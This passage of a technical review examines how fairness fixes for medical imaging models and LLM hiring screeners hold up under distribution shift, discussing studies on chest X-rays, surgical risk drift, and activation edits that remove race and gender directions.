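They then predicted acute kidney injury in 24,852 hospital admissions. They reduced the share of women in the source data from 40% to 25% and deleted half the results of one blood test in the target data. Their method drops that blood test. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between either sex's true or false positive rate and the overall rate. The last column shows the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of predictive performance that suits uncommon outcomes. Higher values are better.

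| Training | Unfairness on target | Predictive performance on target |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| Selected inputs | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| All inputs, fairness constraint | 0.019 | 0.620 |
| Selected inputs, fairness constraint | 0.019 | 0.645 |

The fairness constraint halved the unfairness whether or not the model used the blood test. Choosing the inputs improved the predictions but did not make them fairer, so this experiment supports the method less than the flu simulation does. Both parts of the data also came from the same hospital records, with artificial changes. Singh and colleagues note that the result depends partly on how they filled in the missing values.

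A hospital using the method has to know the causal diagram and which variables will shift before it has any results from the new site. Without outcomes from that site, it can check only the condition for SPD. The method also can't handle a site that directly affects the outcome. Singh and colleagues recommend assuming that variables are independent only where there is good evidence that they are. The method may then find no suitable inputs, but this is better than returning a model that only appears safe.

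Schrouff and colleagues worked out which inputs the method would leave in their own cases. If the site affects only the photographs, the skin model could use only age and sex. If the site affects disease rates, or several things at once as in the real data, the skin model would have no inputs left. The intensive-care model would have none either. A model without inputs can only give everyone the same prediction.

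The flu and kidney examples also combine two shifts, but some useful inputs are unaffected by either. This is more likely with a table of separate measurements than with an image. A hospital can drop an affected blood test, but it can't easily identify and remove the changes a new camera makes to every pixel.

### Fairness as performance on a different population

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* questions the assumption, made so far, that the source data are reliable and the shift is the problem. It defines the fairest model as the one that performs best on a population, possibly hypothetical, with all the unfair causal paths removed. Under this definition, any fairness problem is a problem of distribution shift from the biased source data to the fairer target population.

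Someone who knows the field first has to draw the causal diagram and decide which paths are unfair. This is partly an ethical decision. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, on which the primer builds, describe three sources of bias in medical images:

- **Presentation:** the disease looks different between groups. For example, one region refers patients for ultrasound at a later stage of the disease.
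- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group, for instance because that group has worse access to healthcare.
- **Annotation:** the labels are less accurate for one group. A program that extracts diagnoses from written reports might do worse on reports in some languages.

Different causes can produce identical data. Suppose the records show a disease in 10% of men and 6% of women. Women may have it less often, or they may have it as often as men while doctors miss 40% of their cases. A model that flags fewer women may be right in the first case, but in the second it repeats the doctors' mistakes. No one can distinguish the two cases using the records alone, which is what Jones and colleagues mean by "no fair lunch".

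### When the test data share the bias

Suppose the second explanation is true. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 100 of each have the disease, but the records show it in all 100 men and only 60 of the women. One model reproduces the records exactly, while another finds every real case.

| | Model that reproduces the records | Model that finds every case |
|---|---|---|
| EOD according to the records | 0 | 0 |
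| EOD according to the true condition | 0.40 | 0 |
| False positive gap according to the records | 0 | 0.04 |
| False positive gap according to the true condition | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy according to the records | 100% | 98% |
| Accuracy according to the true condition | 98% | 100% |
| SPD | 0.04 | 0 |

A random split puts records with the same faults in both the repair data and the test data. The model that misses 40% of women's cases would therefore score better on a same-setting test. An engineer who repaired the other model to reduce its false positive gap would treat 40 correct diagnoses as mistakes and look for weights to suppress them. The repair would then pass the test, and more test data from the same hospital would make the result more precise but would not correct it.

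SPD is calculated without the records, so it gives the better score to the right model here. But if women really had the disease less often, SPD would give the better score to a model that diagnosed some healthy women or missed some ill men.

The primer proves a related result about fair representation learning, the approach LAFTR and LFR use to hide people's group membership from the model. If this approach removes information that ordinary training would have used, but loses nothing useful for predicting the test labels, the training and test data must have different distributions. On a same-setting test, it can therefore only lose useful information or have no effect. The proof assumes unlimited data and doesn't cover weight repair. Still, repairs may lose some accuracy on same-setting tests because they no longer reproduce a bias in the labels.

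In an experiment in the primer, biased labels did the most harm when a model could easily recognise the affected group from the image. The experiment relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, trained models on these data, and tested them on the correct labels. Suppose a photograph gives a 60% chance of disease, and the faulty labels affect only women. A model that can recognise women learns a chance of 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% for them and predicts that they are healthy. A model that can't, trained on equal numbers of men and women, learns the average of 45% and 60%, which is 52.5%, and still predicts disease.

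The results fit this reasoning. Accuracy fell for the mislabelled group in several sets of chest X-rays, where groups were easy to recognise. It did not fall significantly where groups were hard to recognise, such as groups defined by sex, age or skin type in skin images. Fair representation learning helped the disadvantaged group when groups were easy to recognise, but made predictions worse for both groups when they were not. These gains were visible because the test data did not have the labelling bias.

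*ABCFair* (2024) also found that the choice of test labels can reverse a comparison. It trained models on biased labels of school performance. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on similarly biased labels but more accurate on unbiased ones. The methods with the best results on the biased test did worse on the unbiased labels.

Automated labels can make the gap between groups look smaller or larger. *False Confidence* (2026) scored the same 76 computer-drawn outlines of neck bones against experts' outlines and against automated ones. With the experts' outlines, the ratio between age groups' scores was 0.952, and the difference was not statistically significant. With the automated outlines, the ratio rounded to 1.000, but the remaining difference was statistically significant because the scores varied so little. According to the paper, an earlier study found that automated labels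 made the gap look larger, moving the ratio from 0.871 to 0.815.

A hospital can look for biased labels before making a repair. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) train models on parts of the data and find where the models confidently disagree with the labels on the rest. If the disagreements are concentrated in one group, its labels may be worse. But the models may also be making systematic mistakes, so Parikh and colleagues treat the result as an indirect estimate. Having experts relabel a random sample from each group would give a more direct answer, as long as the experts don't share the original bias.

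Testing at another hospital helps only if its labels are better or have different faults. If doctors at both hospitals miss the same 40% of women's cases, the repair will appear to work just as well at the second hospital. ProF's count of individual discriminatory instances avoids this problem because it does not use the diagnosis, but it would not detect a model that misses those women because of their symptoms rather than their recorded sex.

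## Chest X-ray models tested at outside hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues tested two medical models at new sites. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked more broadly whether the model that is fairest on a hospital's own patients will also be among the fairest elsewhere. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. They compared only forms of fair training, but a later study tried a weight repair on some of the same data.

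### The models and the images

Each model looked for one of four things: fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), or no abnormality ("no finding"). The collections differ widely in how common these are.

| Collection | Place | Images | Collapsed lung | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (source) | Boston | 357,167 | 3.4% | 14.9% |
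| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 28.4% | Not labelled |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 0.7% | 22.6% |

Yang and colleagues compared patients aged 18–40 with those aged 80–100, Black with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men. Their fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model misses. For the three diseases, this equals EOD. For "no finding", a missed patient is a false positive, because the model has called an ill person healthy.

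They compared plain training with five alternatives. ReSample and GroupDRO give more weight to groups that are rare or badly served. DANN hides the patient's group, whereas An and colleagues used it to hide which dataset an image came from. CDANN hides the group only among patients with the same diagnosis. MA averages the model's weights over the course of training. They trained 3,456 models, one for each combination of four tasks, four sensitive attributes, six methods, 12 settings per method and three random seeds.

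### Fairness at the home hospital

Plain training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the age gap was 20 points, and GroupDRO and DANN could close it with a similar AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Yang and colleagues show the trade-offs only in graphs, but they conclude that a small loss of performance could bring a large gain in fairness.

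Other measures, such as calibration, worsened more. A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the actual risks, so that 30% of patients with a score of 30% are ill. Among the "no finding" models, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups (correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex).

This kind of conflict is hard to avoid when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose it affects 10% of younger patients and 40% of older patients, and a model flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in both groups. The error rates are equal, but 47% of the flagged younger patients are ill, compared with 84% of the flagged older patients, so a doctor would have to interpret the same flag differently for each group.

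### Fairness at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues correlated the models' gaps in Boston with their gaps on the outside images for each of the 16 combinations of task and sensitive attribute. Five of the correlations were negative and three were positive but below 0.5. The highest they reported was 0.98, for effusion and age. The correlation was −0.50 for collapsed lung when Black women were compared with white men, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Judging by its p-value, this correlation was calculated from only about 30 models, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.2 and −0.7. By contrast, a model's AUROC in Boston was a good guide to its AUROC on the outside images in every case.

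A fix that removes a gap in Boston can create one at a hospital that had none. Such overcorrection, as in the constructed example with many middle scores, could produce a negative correlation.

A high correlation also shows only that the models' ranking largely carries over to other hospitals, not how much of a fairness improvement does. If three models have gaps of 2, 6 and 10 points in Boston and 12, 16 and 20 points elsewhere, the correlation is 1, even though every model is 10 points less fair outside Boston.

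Yang and colleagues generally merged the five outside collections for these tests, so a gap between groups could arise because their images came from different mixes of hospitals. By the published proportions, Alicante supplied about 47% of the outside images of people aged 80–100 but 17% of those aged 18–40, so a model that did badly on Alicante's images would seem to do badly on older people.

They also traced how a gap can appear. A plain "no finding" model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between women and men there, but a gap of 3.2 points in Boston. The share of ill patients it called healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and this difference accounts for nearly the whole gap. The calculation shows that the change was mostly in women, but not why it happened. Explaining that would require something like the causal diagrams that Schrouff and colleagues used.

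### Measuring what a model encodes

A network trained only to diagnose disease can still learn to encode a patient's age, race or sex. To measure this, Yang and colleagues froze the trained network and took the values it produced just before its final layer. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the sensitive attribute from these values. The probe's AUROC is 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it ranks every pair of patients correctly.

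In Boston, the models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for a collapsed lung and sex.

### Choosing a model before it reaches the new hospital

This suggested another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues kept only models whose AUROC in Boston was close to that of the best plain model, then compared eight rules for choosing among them. They measured each rule against an "oracle", which uses results from the outside hospitals to pick the model that is fairest there.

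| Selection rule | Data needed from the home hospital | Data needed from the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fairness gap at home | Images, diagnoses and patients' groups | None |
| Weakest encoding of the group | The same, with diagnoses needed only to check performance | None |
| Best overall performance at home | Images and diagnoses | None |
| Oracle | Enough to train the models | Images, diagnoses and patients' groups |

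On average, the models that encoded demographic information most weakly had smaller fairness gaps at outside hospitals than the models with the smallest gaps at the training hospital. When Yang and colleagues chose the fairest model at the training hospital for each training method, DANN's models did best at outside hospitals. Medical Xpress (2024) describes the advantage of adversarial methods such as DANN over "subgroup robustness" methods as slight.

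The p-value for the comparison of the two rules, about 10⁻⁹³, greatly overstates the evidence. The comparison covers 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. The test the researchers used could not have given a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴ on two sets of 42 gaps, even if one rule had beaten the other in every possible pairing. They must have applied it to a larger set of values, probably the 1,000 resampled averages they used to estimate uncertainty. Taking more resamples would lower the p-value further but would not add data from any new hospitals.

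The 42 combinations also vary in quality. CheXpert, from Stanford, is the only outside collection that records race, so it supplies all eight comparisons involving race. VinDr has about 44 images showing a collapsed lung. If the condition is equally common at all ages, about seven of these are of people aged 18–40 and two are of people aged 80–100. One missed case would change the result for the older group by 50 percentage points. Such noise makes the oracle's results look better, since the model with the smallest measured gap may have it by chance.

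In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test any external model on their own data, and to train models on their own data if they have enough.

### Why the correlation does not establish a cause

The correlation is enough for a hospital choosing among finished models, which needs only a measure that predicts fairness elsewhere. It doesn't show that removing the encoding will make a model fairer, which an engineer planning to remove it needs to know.

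The models differed in their training methods and settings, and either could affect the encoding and the gap separately. For example, a setting that makes a network retain less detail about every image might both weaken its encoding of age and make its errors more even. In that case, removing only age information from another network might not reduce its gap.

A model can also encode an attribute without using it. If a neuron tracks age exactly but has an outgoing weight of 0, a probe will easily detect age even though the neuron has no effect on the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that encoding alone does not necessarily make a model unfair.

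Comparing DANN with plain training gives better evidence, because the researchers chose which models to train with it. But DANN also changes many other things a network learns. A cleaner experiment would take one trained network, remove only the information about the group, and test it at another hospital alongside a copy that had lost an equal amount of unrelated information.

### The case against removing demographic information

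Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that completely removing group information would often be harmful. If a network's internal values have the same distribution in every group, its scores do too, so it must flag equal shares of each group (an SPD of 0), whatever their disease rates.

As in the shortlisting example, a model that selects the same share of each group must make mistakes when the groups' true rates differ. If a disease affects 30% of older and 10% of younger patients and the model flags 20% of each, it misses at least a third of the ill older patients and flags some healthy younger ones. Hiding patients' group only among those with the same diagnosis avoids this. The model's error rates are then equal across groups, and they stay equal if only the disease rates change.

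This reasoning favours CDANN over DANN, but DANN had the smallest gaps at outside hospitals in Yang and colleagues' tests. Parikh and colleagues suggest an explanation. They found that common methods don't remove all the information about a patient's group, so earlier gains may have come from partial removal.

In their own tests, the researchers mainly used a method that transforms each group's internal values to match the others'. They also deleted half the positive cases from the group with the lower positive rate, to widen the gap between the groups' rates. The table covers Dutch census records and two tasks from CheXpert, where the groups are women and men. Oedema in the table means fluid in the lungs.

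| Data | Where the group is hidden | Probe's AUROC | Model's AUROC | SPD | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Nowhere | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Among everyone | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Among people with the same outcome | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Oedema | Nowhere | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Oedema | Among everyone | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
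| Oedema | Among people with the same diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart | Nowhere | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Enlarged heart | Among everyone | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Enlarged heart | Among people with the same diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The census results fit the argument well. Hiding the group from everyone almost eliminated SPD, but it made error rates far less equal and the predictions much worse. On the X-rays, the same approach roughly halved the difference in error rates and hardly lowered AUROC, but calibration became less equal between the sexes. The plain X-ray models encoded sex almost perfectly, probably far more strongly than the diagnosis required, so there was surplus information to remove.

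Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the encoding to the lowest level that still supports accurate and fair predictions, rather than eliminating it. They created their shifts by changing disease rates and did not test the models at another hospital, so their X-ray results can't show whether CDANN would outperform DANN there.

### A weight repair tested on outside X-rays

In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on MIMIC-CXR to detect a collapsed lung, repaired the models' weights with other images from the same collection, and tested them on images from other hospitals, in the CheXpert and NIH datasets. The repair for age used 10,360 images, with patients grouped as over 65 or not, and the repair for sex used 14,950.

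SWiFT calculates two numbers for each weight: how strongly it affects the gap in error rates and how strongly it affects the prediction error. It divides the first by the second and uses the tanh function to convert the ratio to a score between 0 and 1. A ratio of 3 gives a score of 0.995, and a ratio of 1/3 gives 0.32. SWiFT then retrains every layer except the last for a few passes through the repair data, multiplying each weight's adjustments by its score. The weights that affect the gap much more than the prediction error can therefore change most. Finally, SWiFT sets the last-layer weights with above-average scores to 0 and retrains that layer.

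The table shows the results for two types of network, averaged over five runs. "Odds gap" is the equalised odds gap.

| Groups and test data | ResNet-50: SPD | ResNet-50: odds gap | DenseNet-121: SPD | DenseNet-121: odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, CheXpert | 0.109 → 0.059 | 0.051 → 0.025 | 0.120 → 0.111 | 0.048 → 0.042 |
| Age, NIH | 0.063 → 0.049 | 0.078 → 0.062 | 0.071 → 0.061 | 0.065 → 0.058 |
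| Sex, CheXpert | 0.013 → 0.010 | 0.013 → 0.007 | 0.012 → 0.009 | 0.010 → 0.009 |
| Sex, NIH | 0.031 → 0.040 | 0.041 → 0.035 | 0.030 → 0.039 | 0.027 → 0.027 |

The age gaps fell in all eight comparisons, though several of the falls were within the variation between runs. AUROC stayed the same or rose slightly in almost all of them. SPD between women and men rose on NIH with both networks. These figures are T₀ and T₁, and the share kept is unknown without the matching gaps on MIMIC-CXR.

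The largest improvement, for age on CheXpert with ResNet-50, is probably overstated. Yan and colleagues chose how long to retrain for age using that network's CheXpert results, so CheXpert was not purely test data in this setting. The smaller improvements on NIH are a safer guide.

They also tested whether it matters which weights change, using a model trained on one collection of skin images and evaluated on another, Fitzpatrick-17k. SPD between skin tones fell from 0.144 to 0.092 with SWiFT's values and to 0.119 with random values, a drop about half as large. Identifying which weights to change helped on a new dataset, but much of the benefit came from retraining on balanced data with a fairness penalty.

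Two other studies report improvements on data from outside the source. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, replaced the last layer of a trained chest X-ray network with gradient boosted decision trees. Combining this with extra training on uncertain or underrepresented cases reduced gaps between groups the most on both CheXpert and MIMIC. They compared groups by the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how common a disease is, so some of these gaps could change with disease rates alone. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added synthetic images to the training data for X-rays, skin and tissue samples. Diagnoses became more accurate for underrepresented groups, especially on data from other distributions.

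### Fairness that changes over time

A model's own hospital also changes over time. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes differently for different groups over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1.74 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. They trained models on records from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them on each quarter's records until 2023. The models follow the design of a risk calculator that surgeons use, but the study did not test them in live care. None of the models had a fairness fix.

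The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. In Ding and colleagues' census models, by contrast, the gaps stayed almost constant from 2014 to 2018. The surgical study covers a longer period that includes the pandemic, when a sepsis model produced 43% more alerts and had to be suspended.

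Davis and colleagues also tested routine updates, which adjusted a model's predicted risks whenever they no longer matched outcomes across all patients. With these updates, the accuracy gap between women and men returned almost to its original size in the readmission model, widened less in the death model, and did not clearly change in the pneumonia model.

For pneumonia, the original model's calibration worsened for men but stayed stable for women, so the two groups became more alike. Updating the model improved calibration more for men, which left a larger gap between the groups than not updating it. Men made up 91% of the patients, so an adjustment fitted to everyone mostly reflects men's data. A routine update could similarly undo a fairness repair by moving one group's scores back across a threshold, but Davis and colleagues did not test this.

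According to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration does not require external validation of clinical AI and relies on developers' own assessments. An earlier version of their paper, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), argues that monitoring a model in use may be more valuable than a guarantee at the outset.

Such monitoring needs a lot of patients. In the veterans' hospitals, about 3,700 women had operations each quarter. If 1% died, a quarterly check of how many of these deaths the model had predicted would cover only 37 women, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A single hospital would have to wait years for that many deaths.

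## Language models that screen job applicants

A company that screens job applicants with a language model can test the model's fairness by submitting the same résumé under different names and comparing the answers, so it gets results much sooner than a hospital that has to wait for patients' outcomes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this approach to test a fairness fix on prompts very different from the ones they used to create it. The fix changes a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a particular input, but not its weights.

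### Instructions against bias

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They gave each résumé names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked a model whether to interview the candidate. The fairness gap is the difference in interview rates between groups. Because the groups have identical résumés, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

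Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another forbade discrimination both against disadvantaged groups and in their favour. The simple prompts contained little else besides the résumé. The realistic prompts added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, averaged over the four instructions.

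| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt with details about Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 points | 11.6 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

All seven models favoured Black candidates once the prompt described Meta, and on average they also favoured women. Meta's careers page mentions people from varied backgrounds, but the gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages.

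These results show that a prompt which appears to work in a simple test can leave a large gap in a realistic one. The instructions may still have reduced the gaps, but the published results include no runs without an instruction for comparison. No instruction was reliably the best. With the one that forbade discrimination in both directions, Mistral's gap was only 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three instructions, but Gemini's was 11.

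Asking for a short explanation before the answer reduced the gap to almost nothing in Gemini and to 3.8 points in GPT-4o. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gap rose to 7.2 points in Gemini and 4.6 in GPT-4o. None of the explanations mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, so a recruiter reading them would not have noticed the bias. The 2026 paper *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated search for such unmentioned influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions.

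### Finding a direction and neutralising it

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. If changing a name from white-associated to Black-associated tends to move the point the same way, that movement is a direction for race. Karvonen and Marks looked for such directions in short, artificial decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023. At every layer, they:

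1. averaged the activations for each group;
2. subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1;
3. measured how far along this direction each group's average lies, and took the midpoint;
4. moved every activation to that midpoint while the model was running, without changing its position in any other direction.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with equal standard deviations. The average activation is (0, 0) for white-associated names and (6, 8) for Black-associated names. The difference between the averages has length 10, and dividing it by 10 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The two averages are therefore at 0 and 10, and their midpoint is at 5.

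Now suppose one résumé's activation is (4, −3) with a white-associated name and (10, 5) with a Black-associated name. Their positions along the direction are also 0 and 10. The edit adds (3, 4) to the first and subtracts (3, 4) from the second, so both end up at (7, 1) and the model can no longer distinguish the two versions.

After the edit, both versions receive the same decision, which could be an interview or a rejection. For example, if the model interviews anyone whose two numbers add up to at least 10, it originally rejects the first version, whose sum is 1, and interviews the second, whose sum is 15. After the edit both sums are 8, so it rejects both.

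The example also shows how the edit could fail on new prompts. Suppose that in a realistic prompt, changing the name moves the activation from (4, −3) to (12, 3), a shift of (8, 6) instead of (6, 8). The edit still moves the first version's activation to (7, 1), but it moves the second's to about (9.2, −0.7). The distance between them falls from 10 to 2.8, but the model could still treat the two versions of the prompt differently.

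### Interview rates after the edit

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on the four models whose weights are public. Besides the Meta prompts, they used prompts with a description of General Motors and an instruction to select only the top 10% of candidates. In a third test, they left out the names and signalled race through membership of a college alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, for Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory for white candidates. Positive figures again mean a bias towards Black candidates.

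| Model | Meta, before → after | General Motors, selective, before → after | Meta, colleges only, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |

The edit reduced the average gap in all 12 comparisons. The college results are especially useful because the edit, which came from scenarios with explicit signs of race, also worked on a hint of race that would remain after removing names. Colleges can signal other things, such as prestige, but an edit aimed at race and gender would probably not have closed a gap unrelated to either.

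However, averaging over the four instructions lets gaps in opposite directions cancel. With the Meta prompts, the average size of the gap after the edit was 1.9 points for Mistral and 1.6 for Gemma-3 12B, reductions of about 83% and 85%. Some individual results were worse. With one instruction, the gap between women and men in Gemma-3 12B rose from 3.6 to 5.4 points. Each group's rate comes from about 220 decisions, so one changed decision moves it by almost half a point, and part of the remaining variation is noise.

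These are T₀ and T₁ of the five scores. Karvonen and Marks report no gaps for the artificial scenarios, so the share of the improvement that carried over is unknown. They also didn't look for directions in the realistic prompts, so T\* is unknown too. But the average gaps were already so small that a local edit could hardly have reduced them further.

The edit reduced general ability only slightly in most cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

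The effect on hiring decisions was larger. In the Meta test, Mistral's interview rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for white candidates stayed near 33%. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 48% to 67% for white candidates and from 59% to 67% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap would not require raising both groups' rates. In the General Motors test, Gemma-3 12B went from interviewing 59% of candidates to 74%, although the prompt asked for the top 10%. The résumés have no labels showing who deserved an interview, so nobody can tell whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates.

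### When the direction does not carry over

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success in an earlier study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, which used two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They looked for directions that carried information about race when a model decided on university applications, then replaced the values along those directions with an average over all races. Their bias score measures how much the decision on one application varies when the name suggests a different race. It runs from 0, for identical decisions, to 50.

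The table shows what happened when they took Gemma's directions from university applications written as ordinary sentences and used them elsewhere.

| New setting | Bias score, before → after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 7.3 → 2.7 | +4 points |
| University applications as a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | −37 points |
| University applications that state the person's race | 22.3 → 4.8 | +21 points |

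The second result is a failure despite the lower score, because the model's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. In the third setting, averaging all the activations at that layer worked almost as well, so the directions for race added little. Even the success on job applications is less clear than it looks, because removing randomly chosen directions reduced the score to 4.0.

Instructions against bias failed in a similar way. Gemma's bias score on job applications more than doubled when it was asked not to discriminate. Stronger wording reduced the score to 0, but only because the model then rejected every applicant.

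Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and chose artificial scenarios partly to see whether their edit would generalise. They used larger models and edited one direction each for race and gender at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited 500 dimensions of Gemma at a single layer. Any of these differences could explain why one edit generalised and the other mostly didn't, and neither study tested them separately.

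The effect of an edit also depends on what it does to the located features. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) selected neurons by how much they responded to a change of demographic attribute, ignoring whether the response rose or fell. Setting more of these neurons to zero did not steadily reduce the bias, and sometimes reversed it. Moving activations to a midpoint avoids some of this risk because both groups end up at the same point.

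A model that shows almost no gap in a simple test may also still represent groups differently internally. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from beginners. Pushing Gemma-2 2B's activations along this direction raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. Stating a person's income group, race or gender could change their position along the direction even when the model's answers hardly changed. The evidence is weaker for race and gender than for income, since one of the paper's captions reports no significant differences for them. If these internal differences are common, they might help explain why a longer prompt can bring out a bias that a short one doesn't.

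### Tests on newer models

Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and developers have released several generations since. No published study appears to have tried the same edit on models from 2026, but some have measured bias in newer models or tested instructions on them.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications. The two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white person. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. All the later models either favoured Black candidates or had no significant gap. Among the four released in 2026, the gap in favour of Black candidates was 1.6 points for GLM-5.1, 1.0 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.7 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.1 (not significant) for GPT-5.4-mini.

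These gaps are much smaller than those in the Meta test, but that doesn't prove the problem is solved in newer models. The prompts gave the employer's name, the job title and the location, but included no description of the company's culture, demand for selectivity or instruction against bias.

A model can have a small average gap and still make many unequal decisions. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the white candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black candidate in 904. These nearly cancel out in the average, but the two names got different decisions in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of these differences may be random, because a language model can give different answers to identical prompts even at its most predictable setting.

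In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score Japanese résumés from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher than those with men's names. When the researchers removed the names, the two versions of each prompt became identical, but 17% of the pairs still received different scores.

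Telling the models to ignore the name and gender reduced the gap by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Removing the names reduced it by 0.135 points, nearly the whole gap, because nothing else distinguished the two versions. Real résumés contain other clues, such as colleges and hobbies, so removing names would probably achieve less in practice. Replacing the name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of those requests.

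Instructions to be fair did somewhat better in *RupeeBias* (2026), which asked models to estimate salaries for people in India. They usually reduced the differences between groups, but increased them for GLM 5.1 in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Asking models for reasons isn't a dependable alternative, since it reduced bias in some models and increased it in others in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural clues.

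### Changing the link between an attribute and the label

In the hiring tests, the prompt changes but the link between race and qualifications doesn't, because every group has the same résumés. In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead kept the task the same and changed how strongly an attribute was associated with the correct label, which is the dependence shift that Lin and colleagues describe. None of their five tasks involves hiring.

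One task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions Black people. The strength of the link is:

α = share of toxic comments among those that mention Black people / share among the rest

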